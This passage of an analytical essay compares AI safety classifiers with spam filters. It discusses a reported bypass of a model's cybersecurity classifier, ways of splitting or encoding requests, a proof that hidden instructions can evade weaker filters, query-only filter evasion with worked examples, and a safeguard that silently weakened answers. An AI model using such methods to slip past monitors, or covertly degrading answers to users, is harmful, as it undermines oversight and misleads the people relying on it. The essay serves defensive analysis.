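Anthropic and Moussouris may be describing the same output. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing the fixes. A script that tests whether a flaw has been fixed often works by trying to trigger it, so the same script can confirm the fix on a repaired program and demonstrate an attack on an unrepaired copy.

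Anthropic accepts that the Amazon researchers got past a safeguard, but says they reached only routine defensive work that its classifiers block as a precaution. It sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, and the classifiers are supposed to block both the ambiguous and the harmful ones. Looking for vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous because defenders do it too, while building a chain of exploits counts as harmful.

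This seems the most accurate reading, but an honest programmer might also have sent the request that Fable 5 refused. A system that judged meaning better would have treated requests to review code and to fix it alike, because the two tasks have much in common. It could have done so by blocking both or by allowing both, and the wording of the requests doesn't settle which would have been right.

The evidence about the danger favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic found the same flaws with several weaker models, and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the single exploit. About 100 security professionals signed a letter against the controls, though they had not read the report when they first signed. However, Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced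 model. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also rejected the argument that other models could do the same. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the Amazon report.

### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic's new classifier stops over 99% of attempts that use the reported technique, and the company adds that the output from the rest may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Moussouris was therefore wrong that the behaviour couldn't be stopped, but she was right to warn of drawbacks, because the classifier raises extra false alarms in ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is little guide to how the classifier would handle a request that nobody has reported yet.

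When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. Someone who repeats the Amazon researchers' request may still get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it. Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes more sense for tasks that only the stronger model can do.

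A simple calculation shows why the text can't settle such cases. Suppose that a share $q$ of the people who send a particular request mean harm. Let $H$ be the harm done by answering one of them, beyond what they could do with other tools, and let $C$ be the cost of refusing an honest user. Blocking the request does more good than harm if

$$qH>(1-q)C$$

A classifier that interprets a request perfectly can estimate $q$ and $H$ well, but it must give the same result to everyone who sends those words. If one sender in 1,000 means harm, blocking is worthwhile only when $H$ is more than 999 times $C$. Anthropic's tests suggest that $H$ was small for the Amazon request, because many other models could do the same work. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces $C$, because the honest user still gets an answer.

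Anthropic has proposed a standard for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The four criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. None of them depends on whether the successful prompt meant the same as a refused one. A request with a new meaning that unlocks something dangerous would therefore score higher than a faithful rewording that unlocks something trivial.

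### Four ways to get forbidden help

People often call any successful prompt a rewording, but attackers do several different things, and better reading helps against only some of them.

| What the attacker does | Where the evidence of harm lies | What better reading could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a request | In the request | Recognise it |
| Hides the meaning in context | In the prompt and answer together, or behind a code | Recognise it, given all the text and enough computation |
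| Splits a task into harmless parts | Across many requests | Very little, if the classifier reads one request at a time |
| Asks for something with both good and bad uses | Outside the text | Estimate the odds |

Label flip rates measure how often a classifier changes its label when a text is reworded. These changes mostly reflect a weakness of today's classifiers, since the meaning is still in the text and a person who knew the subject would usually see it. Pinneri and Louizos made small guard models somewhat more consistent when text is reworded, without new human labels, which suggests that developers can still improve these classifiers.

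A classifier can't detect meaning hidden in context just by reading a single message well. If the prompt defines a code for the answer, the classifier has to see both, as an exchange classifier does. Bassani and Sanchez, in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guard models on altered inputs that ranged from typos to ciphers and veiled expressions. A guard model can handle typos if it recognizes common misspellings, but it has to decode a cipher and identify what a veiled expression alludes to.

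An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that are each harmless on their own. A fraudster might ask for a polite letter from a bank, then for a translation, then for a list of common surnames. Even a classifier that understood meaning perfectly should approve each of these requests. To catch this, the developer has to look at the requests together, which is harder if the attacker uses several accounts or several companies' models. The Amazon case was partly like this, because the researchers themselves did some of the work of turning fixes into test scripts.

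The purpose of a text can be ambiguous even when the developer has all of it and it has only one meaning, because honest and dishonest people would both write it. Google can check the rest of a site for scaled content abuse, but a developer needs to know something about the sender to resolve the ambiguity. More context within the conversation can help a little, though a dishonest user can easily claim to own the code.

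Premise 1 covers two different situations. In the first, the attacker has only reworded a request. Classifiers can improve at catching this, and an attacker may eventually run out of phrasings that work. In the second, the attacker doesn't need to reword anything because the text never revealed the purpose of the request. Even an ideal text classifier will then either block honest users or let some dishonest ones get help.

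### The limit for filters weaker than the model

Context can also hide meaning so well that no practical filter could find it. Ball and colleagues prove this for an attacker who hides an instruction in a time-lock puzzle. Their main theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has to let innocent prompts through. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that people send a great variety of innocent prompts. Finally, it assumes that the filter can't fully inspect the model's internal workings when the filter is in use, although the filter's designers can try prompts on the model during training.

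The puzzle they use depends on repeated squaring. Its solution is

$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes, $r$ is a random number and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in all, and extra computers don't speed this up because each step needs the result of the one before. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

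For example, suppose $n=33=3\times 11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. An outsider squares 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 at each step, and gets 16. The maker can instead replace the exponent, $2^{10}=1024$, with its remainder after division by $(3-1)(11-1)=20$, which is 4, and compute $2^4=16$. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large $t$, the outsider needs a long computation while the maker still needs only a short one. The attacker chooses $t$ so that the model has time to finish the computation but the filter doesn't.

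An encrypted message would normally stand out as gibberish, so the attacker in the proof hides it in the random choices a language model makes between likely next words. If "hello" and "hi" were equally likely to open a prompt, a program could write "hello" for a 0 and "hi" for a 1. The attacker encrypts the harmful instruction, with the puzzle's solution as the key, and uses the resulting digits to make every such choice in an otherwise ordinary prompt. Encrypted digits look random to anyone without the key, so the prompt looks exactly like one written with real random choices. The model receiving the prompt recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle to get the key, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

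Under these assumptions, reading more skillfully would not help the filter, because nothing that it can compute distinguishes the harmful prompt from an innocent one. In the early 1990s, cryptographers proposed combating email spam by making senders solve a puzzle that took a fixed amount of computation for every message. Here the attacker uses the puzzle instead, and the filter doesn't have enough time to solve it.

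This result is a weaker guide to practice because it relies on a model that Ball and colleagues designed to decode and obey such prompts. An ordinary chatbot would answer the innocent question the prompt appears to contain. Models that can run programs for minutes at a time come closer to having the necessary computing power, but something would still have to make them look for a hidden message in the choice between "hello" and "hi".

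Two further theorems concern a model that cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker can use. No filter with a practical running time can then detect the harmful prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. Ball and colleagues connect this to research on deceptive models, which behave well when they detect signs of testing. The history of spam has no equivalent, because search engines never secretly worked for spammers.

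A filter could also rewrite each prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a message hidden in the exact choice of words. The researchers show that the message can survive if the attacker encodes it like a watermark that withstands the same edits, but they also say that fully provable watermarks of this kind are beyond the current state of the art. Paraphrasing, which helps attackers evade plagiarism detectors, might therefore help the defender here, at the risk of distorting some honest requests.

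The results concern filters outside the model and leave other defences open. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to involve the model's internals. Once the model has decrypted an instruction, its internal activity should contain some trace of it, which a monitor with access to that activity might find. The theorem neither shows that this would work nor rules it out. A developer that guards its own model has this access, but a company that rents the model over the internet usually doesn't. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful instructions, including those it has just decoded. A filter on the answers can still catch a bomb recipe, because the puzzle hides only the user's request.

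The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would make the model redundant and would itself need to be made safe. This objection is weaker if the filter outputs only a score, because a user who tricked it could get a wrong score but not harmful instructions. Making the filter safe would then be a narrower problem than making the chatbot safe, though developers would still have to pay to run two large models on every request.

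## What an attacker learns from each attempt

The attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof needs only one prompt, because the filter cannot distinguish it from an innocent one. Real attackers usually fail at first and try again. Premise 2 holds that they learn from each rejection, and how quickly they learn depends on how soon the feedback comes, how much information it contains, and how certain they can be of its cause.

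### A plagiarism checker, a search engine and a chatbot

A spammer can test a spun article before posting it. Zhang and colleagues describe how The Best Spinner can submit each draft to CopyScape, a public plagiarism checker, and return only versions that pass. The result comes quickly and is easy to interpret, since a draft fails when it shares too much text with a page CopyScape can find. But CopyScape is only a stand-in for the search engine, and passing its check doesn't show whether Google will recognise the article as a copy or ignore it because of the site it appears on.

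Google tells spammers much less. When a human reviewer penalises a site, the owner gets a message in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. When SpamBrain demotes a site, the owner gets no message and can't appeal, according to Rijo. The owner can see that traffic has fallen, but a new competitor or an ordinary ranking change could also explain that. Testing a repair is slow. Google says a site may improve if its systems learn "over a period of months" that the site follows the rules. Even the right repair may have no visible effect. If the site ranked well because of spammy links and Google has cancelled their value, removing the links won't restore its rank.

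The delay hurts a spammer with one site more than a spammer with hundreds, who can build the sites in different ways and see which ones keep their rank. Each round still takes months, but the spammer can test many methods at once.

People who use Fable 5 in an app see a notice when a classifier has blocked their request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that programmers who use the model through the API, the interface for other software, get a refusal with a reason and a category. An attacker therefore learns within seconds that a classifier blocked the request and roughly which subject triggered it.

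| Attempt | How soon feedback comes | What it tells | Certainty about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spun draft sent to a plagiarism checker | Before posting | Whether the draft matches a known page | High for the checker, low for the search engine |
| Site that SpamBrain demotes | Months, to find out whether a repair worked | Traffic has fallen | Low |
| Request that Fable 5's classifiers block | Seconds | A classifier blocked it, and the general subject | High |

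Premise 2 is therefore stronger for chatbots than for web search, where the comparison with spam began.

### The cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how much an attacker can do with very little feedback. Their attacker can submit any message to a filter but learns only whether the filter flags it. The attacker has an ideal message in mind, such as the most persuasive advertisement, and every change to it has a cost. The aim is to find the cheapest message that passes. If $c(x)$ is 1 when the filter flags message $x$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $a(x)$ is the cost of sending $x$ instead of the ideal message, the lowest cost the attacker can hope for is

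$$\text{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0}a(x)$$

The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is, in the simplest case, the smallest number of words an attacker must add or remove to get a message past the filter. The attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes. Trying every combination of $n$ words would take $2^n$ tests, which is infeasible even for 100 words. Lowd and Meek asked when an attacker could find the minimum with a number of tests that grows only polynomially, like $n^2$ or $n^3$.

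They showed this is possible against linear filters. Suppose such a filter blocks any message whose word weights add up to more than 5, and a spammer wants to send "cheap pills". The weights are 4 for "cheap", 5 for "pills", −2 for "thanks", −2 for "meeting", −1 for "lunch", 0 for "photo", −1 for "regards" and −4 for "attached". The spammer doesn't know these weights and sees only whether each message passes. To keep the example short, the spammer only adds words to the advertisement.

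| Words added to "cheap pills" | Score (hidden) | Result | What the spammer does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Blocked | Adds words from an ordinary email |
| thanks, meeting, lunch, photo | 4 | Passes | Tries leaving out "photo" |
| thanks, meeting, lunch | 4 | Passes | Tries leaving out "lunch" |
| thanks, meeting | 5 | Passes | Tries leaving out "meeting" |
| thanks | 7 | Blocked | Puts "meeting" back and leaves out "thanks" |
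| meeting | 7 | Blocked | Tries replacing both words with another one |
| regards | 8 | Blocked | Tries a different word |
| attached | 5 | Passes | Stops |

The filter blocks the advertisement on its own, so the spammer can't do better than adding one word. The spammer found that word without learning any of the filter's weights.

Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure, which drops unnecessary changes and then tries to replace two changes with one, never ends with more than twice as many changes as necessary. If a passing message with less than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would help more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the procedure would have made that swap instead of stopping. The proof assumes that every change is equally undesirable to the attacker. For filters that use continuous quantities instead of the presence or absence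 of words, an attacker can get as close as desired to the least undesirable set of changes that passes, even if some changes are more undesirable than others.

Evading a filter can be much easier than understanding it. Lowd and Meek also proved that working out whether a given word can ever affect a linear filter's output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends their evasion result to a broader family of filters, again without mapping the boundary between what passes and what doesn't.

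Some filters resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek give the example of one that passes only two messages. An attacker who has one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message. Nobody could use such a filter for email, but it shows that feedback isn't always enough to guide the search.

### How many tests it takes

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, then simulated an attacker who disguised spam by changing words chosen from 23,000 dictionary words. The typical disguise needed 10 word changes to pass one filter and 23 to pass the other, and more than half the time it was within 17% of the fewest changes possible. But finding it typically took 119,000 test messages against the first filter and 261,000 against the second. When the attacker chose from only 1,000 words, it typically took between 9,000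 and 25,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list, and the disguises needed somewhat more changes.

These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never got started, 28% for the first filter and 16% for the second. Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse, though, and expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer tests.

A spammer can also learn once which words help messages pass a filter, then add them to many messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much feedback improves such a word list. Without feedback, the best approach was to choose words common in public text but rare in spam. With the best of these lists, it took 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past one filter and 149 to do the same with the other. With feedback from test messages, 30 words were enough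 for either filter.

Feedback probably helps a spammer more than this roughly fivefold reduction suggests. The list drawn from news articles worked best against the first filter but worst against the second, where it needed 735 words. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use. Random dictionary words hurt the spammer's chances, because spammers had used them so often that filters associated them with spam.

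Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a way to make such tests less useful. The filter treats common words as neutral and relies only on words from a particular person's vocabulary that an attacker is unlikely to guess. A spammer who tests messages on their own account then learns little about anyone else's filter. This defense is harder for an AI company that runs the same classifier for all its customers, since a jailbreak that one person finds will probably work for others.

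A safety classifier built on a language model is far from linear, so Lowd and Meek's guarantees don't apply to it. Even so, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported an automated attack that succeeded against leading safety classifiers using only flagged-or-not answers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) found that most of 12 published defences failed over 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them.

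These researchers were skilled and had plenty of computing power, and Davies and colleagues spent months developing their attack. The results show that such attacks are possible, but they don't show that ordinary users can carry them out. They also suggest that hiding a classifier's score won't be enough, and that a company should also either detect the testing or limit how many tests an attacker can make.

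### Rate limits and account bans

Suppose a company allows each account 100 requests a day. The 261,000 tests from the Hotmail experiment would then take one account more than seven years, but would take 1,000 accounts less than three days.

Attackers get extra accounts to avoid rate limits. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) recommends rate limits but calls them a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) reported that attackers created fake accounts in parallel to get round Facebook's limits. Link spammers similarly post through proxies, partly so that fewer articles come from any one address. A rate limit is therefore weak if attackers can easily get another account. Identity checks could make that harder.

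Bans make testing harder because the attacker has to keep replacing accounts. If a company closes an account after 20 flagged requests, and the classifier flags half of an attacker's tests, each account lasts for about 40 tests. The 261,000 tests would then use up more than 6,500 accounts. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they acknowledge that the repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned.

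Banning users based on a count of flags would also ban honest people. A biologist could easily have reached 20 flags in a day with Fable 5's original classifiers. A ban has to depend on what kind of requests the classifier flagged and how they relate to each other.

### Patterns across many requests

An attacker who is testing a filter sends an unusual series of requests, even if each one looks ordinary. In Lowd and Meek's procedure, each test differs from an earlier one by only a few words. Comparing shingles would easily match long messages that differ by one or two words, although it fails against a spun article with every fourth word changed. The attacker could change more words each time to avoid a match, but would then be less certain which change had affected the result.

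Davies and colleagues recommend reviewing requests in batches. They consider their attack hard to stop by judging one exchange at a time, but it took hundreds of thousands of requests and set off many flags, so a company that reviewed batches would have a good chance of noticing it.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it similarly aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it could detect them before people used them widely. To do this, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said the records would help it find false positives and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the records and to log every time an employee looked at them.

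Customers lose some privacy under this defence. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some organisations that test AI models withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the new policy.

Detection across requests also takes time, since the pattern has to build up first. Stein and colleagues describe a phishing attack on Facebook that began with a small set of accounts and took over more as users gave away their passwords. Facebook's system detected it in the eighth hour, by which time the attackers were sending thousands of messages an hour. A delay of a few hours may be acceptable when the attack is phishing or the attacker is still looking for a jailbreak, but not when the attacker already has one and needs only a few dangerous answers.

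An attacker can also divide the tests among several companies so that none of them sees the whole series. If a guard model is open, the attacker can download it and test privately, leaving no record. The downloaded copy is only a stand-in, like a spammer's plagiarism checker, unless the target product uses the same guard model.

### Delayed and silent responses

Bursztein advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to delay it as long as they can. Stein and colleagues describe a cycle in which an attack begins, the defender detects it and responds, and the attacker eventually notices and changes method. The defence keeps working until the attacker notices, so Facebook let suspected phishers see their own messages as if it had delivered them, while hiding the messages from the intended victims.

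Hiding a block from a spammer works because the sender and the recipient are different people. With a chatbot, the person who sends the request also reads the answer, so to hide a block, the company has to return something that looks like a real answer but is less useful. It can't delay the answer for long, though it can delay a ban. If it blocks dangerous requests at once but closes the account a week later, the attacker won't know which requests led to the ban.

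If a safeguard weakens an answer without saying so, the attacker still gets some feedback, because they can judge the answer's quality. Suppose the attacker guesses correctly three times out of four whether an answer has been weakened. Taking the majority of five independent guesses raises that to about 90%. Hiding the weakening would then make the attacker send about five times as many requests, which would also give the company more chances to spot the pattern.

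### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried a safeguard that responded silently to work on developing advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train these models. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up competitors who might not have adequate safeguards.

Fable 5 answered these requests itself with reduced abilities, rather than quietly passing them to a weaker model as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Willison (2026) preserves the original wording of the system card, which said that the model would "not fall back to a different model" and that users would not see the safeguards. It listed methods including altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but the card's list of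 changes confirms that an earlier version existed, and a later section says that the model's capabilities were modified while it was running.

Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, but only in a 319-page document, and users had no way of knowing when an answer had been weakened. According to Fortune, critics felt that a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. The safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one) already did this.

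Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. The real share was probably lower, since organisations that develop AI tend to be heavy users.

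The secrecy also affected people whose answers were normal. An AI researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard had interfered. Someone whose harmless request had set off the safeguard wouldn't know to rephrase it, complain or use another model.

Silently weakening answers could also have distorted research on the model. On a test of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts, which probably explains much of the gap. If the safeguard had silently weakened the answers instead, outside testers might have concluded that Fable 5 was simply worse at programming.

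Within two days, Anthropic apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". In the apps, requests that trigger this safeguard now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and on the API they are refused with a reason. The updated system card confirms both changes. The restriction stayed, so the changes didn't satisfy critics such as Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who objected to Anthropic using its best model for AI research while denying that use to others.

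### Who needs to be told

For years, Google has demoted sites without telling their owners. When SpamBrain demotes an honest owner's site by mistake, the owner is in a similar position to the AI researcher who gets a weakened answer, and in some ways a worse one. The owner can't appeal, and may spend months fixing something that wasn't the cause. If Google gave owners a reason, they would also rely less on consultants' guesses about each spam update.

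Google can stay silent about demotions partly because it serves searchers, not the people whose sites it demotes. A searcher gets a useful page from another site and doesn't need to know which sites Google demoted. Anthropic's hidden safeguard, however, affected its paying customers, who were relying on the answers.

Telling users why a request was blocked also helps attackers less than it may seem to. If Fable 5 tells a user that a classifier blocked a request for its biology content, an attacker learns slightly more than from a bare refusal. But Davies and colleagues succeeded when they received only bare refusals, so leaving out the category would probably slow a skilled attacker only a little, while making it harder for an honest programmer to work out what had gone wrong. A company can name the category and still withhold the classifier's score and the words that raised it, which would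 help an attacker much more when testing small changes.

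## What evasion costs and what a success is worth

An attacker who tests small changes pays for each test in time, accounts or computing power. Premise 3 holds that these costs are low compared with what a success earns. For a single attempt, the attacker's expected profit is

$$\pi = p\,q\,v - c$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting past the filter, $v$ is what a success would be worth without any disguise, $q$ is the share of that value that survives the disguise, and $c$ is the cost of the attempt. A better filter lowers $p$, but a defender can also try to raise $c$ or lower $v$.

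### A game between a spammer and a filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which each side has its own payoffs. In their experiments the spammer earned 20 points for every spam message the filter missed and usually paid 1 point for every word added or replaced. If $V$ is the value of getting a message through and $W$ is the cost of the cheapest disguise that works, the spammer uses the disguise only when

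$$W<V$$

Disguising a message is worthwhile if it takes 12 changed words but not if it takes 25. The defender earned 1 point for each message it classified correctly and lost 1 point for each spam message it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked, depending on the experiment.

A small example shows how the spammer and the defender respond to each other. Suppose 100 spam emails and six legitimate ones contain the word "pills", and four of the legitimate ones also contain "meeting". The spammer can add "meeting" to each spam email for 1 point, and the defender loses 10 points for each false alarm. Each cell gives the spammer's payoff, then the defender's.

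| The filter blocks emails with | Spammer changes nothing | Spammer adds "meeting" |
|---|---|---|
| "pills" but not "meeting" | 0, 84 | 1,900, −116 |
| "pills" and "meeting" | 2,000, −138 | −100, 62 |
| "pills", with or without "meeting" | 0, 40 | −100, 40 |

A filter trained on unaltered emails follows the rule in the top row, so the spammer adds "meeting" and earns 1,900 points. A defender who expects this blocks the emails with both words, and the spammer loses 100 points. But then the spammer does better by leaving out "meeting", which makes the original rule better for the defender, and the cycle starts again.

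The defender can get out of the cycle by blocking every email that mentions pills. This rule scores 40 points whatever the spammer does, but it blocks all six legitimate emails. If each false alarm lost the defender 100 points instead of 10, the rule would score −500, and letting all the spam through would be better, at −94. The penalty for false alarms therefore limits how well the defender can respond to evasion.

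Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. When each false alarm carried a 10-point penalty, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. A filter built to account for these disguises missed 93 and 164, respectively. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms than the ordinary filter, because a spammer who disguises every message no longer sends plain spam, so an email that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate. When the researchers let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's score kept alternating between two values.

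These results favour the defender, because the defender knew the spammer's costs and methods and the spammer didn't expect the filter to adapt. But the spammer had the advantage of knowing the filter completely, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. They studied attackers who have to learn about a filter by testing it.

### What spammers paid and earned

Article spinning was cheap. Zhang and colleagues found an advertisement offering to spin and post 500 articles for $5, or one cent each. The Best Spinner cost $77 a year. People who reworded articles by hand earned perhaps $2 to $8 an hour, so an article that took 15 minutes would have cost 50 to 200 times as much as a spun one.

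The income from a single piece of spam could be even smaller. In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and redirected some of its links to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy it advertised. Over 26 days, the part of the network they observed tried to send almost 350 million pharmacy emails. These led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or about one attempt for every 12 million emails. The purchases would have totaled $2,732.

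Hiring someone to send that many emails would have cost over $25,000 at the going rate, so Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. The researchers estimated that the whole network brought in about $7,000 a day in pharmacy sales, but this estimate is very rough because it depends on only 28 orders from one campaign.

Filters already stopped nearly all of this spam. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about seven in every 100,000 of the pharmacy emails reach the inbox. That would be an excellent record for a safety classifier, but it didn't put Storm out of business, because sending another 100,000 emails cost its operators almost nothing.

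Search spammers may have had an even easier time. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker describe infiltrating a network of hacked websites that manipulated search results to send people to scams. They were surprised to find that it was modest in size and that its membership changed little, unlike email spam networks. This suggested that defenders were doing little to disrupt it, and evasion can be easy because nobody has tried hard to prevent it.

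### The banks behind the spam

Spammers could send email in many ways but depended on a few banks to get paid. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the business from the email to the sale. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the shops, and placed over 100 orders for drugs, replica watches and handbags, and pirated software. With help from the company that issued their payment cards, they identified the banks that received the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised.

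Most spammers worked on commission, typically 30–50% of each sale, for an organisation that ran the shops, took payments through these banks and arranged delivery. One bank could therefore serve many spammers.

To compare possible targets, Levchenko and colleagues added the price of replacing a lost resource to the sales the seller would miss in the meantime. Suppose a pharmacy takes in $7,000 a day. If it loses its web address and takes ten minutes to register another, it pays about a dollar and misses roughly $50 in sales. If it loses its bank and needs three weeks to find another, it misses $147,000 in sales.

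The pharmacy may also lose money it has already earned. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, according to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). For this pharmacy, 180 days of holdbacks would come to another $126,000.

McCoy and colleagues could test whether losing a bank hurt these businesses, because card networks and brand owners had started acting against them. An investigator would buy something from a shop to identify its bank, then complain to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. The researchers followed 40 sales organisations for two years and attempted 676 orders.

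In late 2011, one large software company began complaining systematically about shops selling counterfeits of its products. Many organisations lost their banks and struggled to replace them, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that the campaign had decimated online sales of counterfeit software by credit card. Brand owners ran a less careful and less effective campaign against pharmacies. Some organisations closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, but many survived. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the same research found merchant accounts generally fell out of use within a month of a complaint.

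Complaints to banks worked better than text filters because the sellers couldn't avoid them by changing their advertisements. Few banks would knowingly accept these sellers, and Visa and MasterCard could fine or cut off those that did. A company that sells web addresses for a dollar has much less reason to look into its customers.

The sellers did adapt. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that tried to block investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through. They used ordinary anti-fraud software and blacklists they shared with each other. The investigators now had to look like ordinary customers to get past the processors' filter.

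Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get an answer for their own use has no customers or bank to lose. Pressure on payments could affect people who sell jailbreaks or stolen accounts, or who use a model for fraud. It wouldn't do much to stop someone who wants to make a weapon.

### Seizing domains

Brand owners had much less success when they went after web addresses. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied sellers of counterfeit luxury goods, who filled Google's results with pages that led to their shops. At the time, seven of the ten results for "cheap louis vuitton" led to counterfeits. The researchers collected search results for eight months, identified 52 campaigns, and found that existing measures against them had limited impact.

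A counterfeit seller could replace a seized domain for a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much. The seller could set up the new site in minutes and have it ranking well in search results within a day. The brand owner had to find the site, file a claim and wait days or weeks for a judge. Brand owners usually saved money by seizing hundreds or thousands of domains at once, which left many shops open until the next batch. A counterfeit handbag cost as little as $20 to make and sold for $250, so one sale could pay for dozens of new domains.

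Many of the pages in the search results were on hacked websites, which brand owners couldn't easily seize because innocent people owned them. Google could mark such a site with the warning "This site may be hacked", but it typically put the warning only on the home page, and the pages that sent people to the shops were often elsewhere on the site. Users could also click through the warning.

The sellers also made detection more expensive. Some pages showed the shop only after a browser had run the page's code, so a search engine had to run a full browser for each page to see what visitors saw. For a company that crawls billions of pages, that could cost far more than the trick cost the sellers.

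Account bans have a similar weakness. If an attacker can replace an account for a few dollars and a company spends an hour of staff time on each ban, each ban costs the company more than it costs the attacker.

### The cost in quality

A disguise can also make the attacker's message less useful, which lowers $q$. Link spammers hardly need to worry about this, because their articles only have to fool a crawler. Email spammers have to be more careful, because a message that is changed too much won't sell anything.

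With a language model, evasion makes the answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by testing Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right when asked normally. Under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, it got 32.3% and 49% right.

Those falls are larger than they look, because guessing among four options gives 25%. When asked normally, the model scored 49 points above guessing. It kept only about 15% of that advantage under the more damaging attack and about half under the other. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can probably find other disguises that lower the model's score less.

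The loss of quality from paraphrasing shrank quickly as the tools improved, and readers found GPT-3's paraphrases almost as clear as the originals. The loss of quality from jailbreaks may shrink too, because a more capable model should be better at following a disguised request while still solving the problem.

There is also reason to expect the penalty to last. A paraphrasing tool only has to rewrite a finished text, while a jailbroken model has to work out the answer and disguise it at the same time. Better classifiers may also force attackers to use heavier disguises. Cunningham and colleagues tested the attacks on only one model, so showing a trend would require running the same attacks on several generations of models.

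Even if the penalty stays the same, the disguised answers will improve as models do. A model that scored 95% when asked normally would score about 59% if an attack halved its advantage over guessing. That is ten points more than Opus 4 scored under the milder attack. So developers can't assume that a penalty that makes today's answers useless will do the same for the next model.

### Many small successes or one large one

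The main objection to comparing safety classifiers with spam filters is that spammers need volume, while someone planning a catastrophe may need to succeed only once. In an invented example, a spammer earns an average of 10 cents from each email that gets through, while an attacker wants an answer that would cause $10 billion of damage.

| | Spammer | Attacker seeking one dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
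| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Total cost of the attempts | $5 | $1,000 |
| If 1 in 10,000 gets through | $10 income, $5 profit | 9.5% chance of success, $950 million expected damage |
| If 1 in 100,000 gets through | $1 income, $4 loss | 1.0% chance of success, $100 million expected damage |

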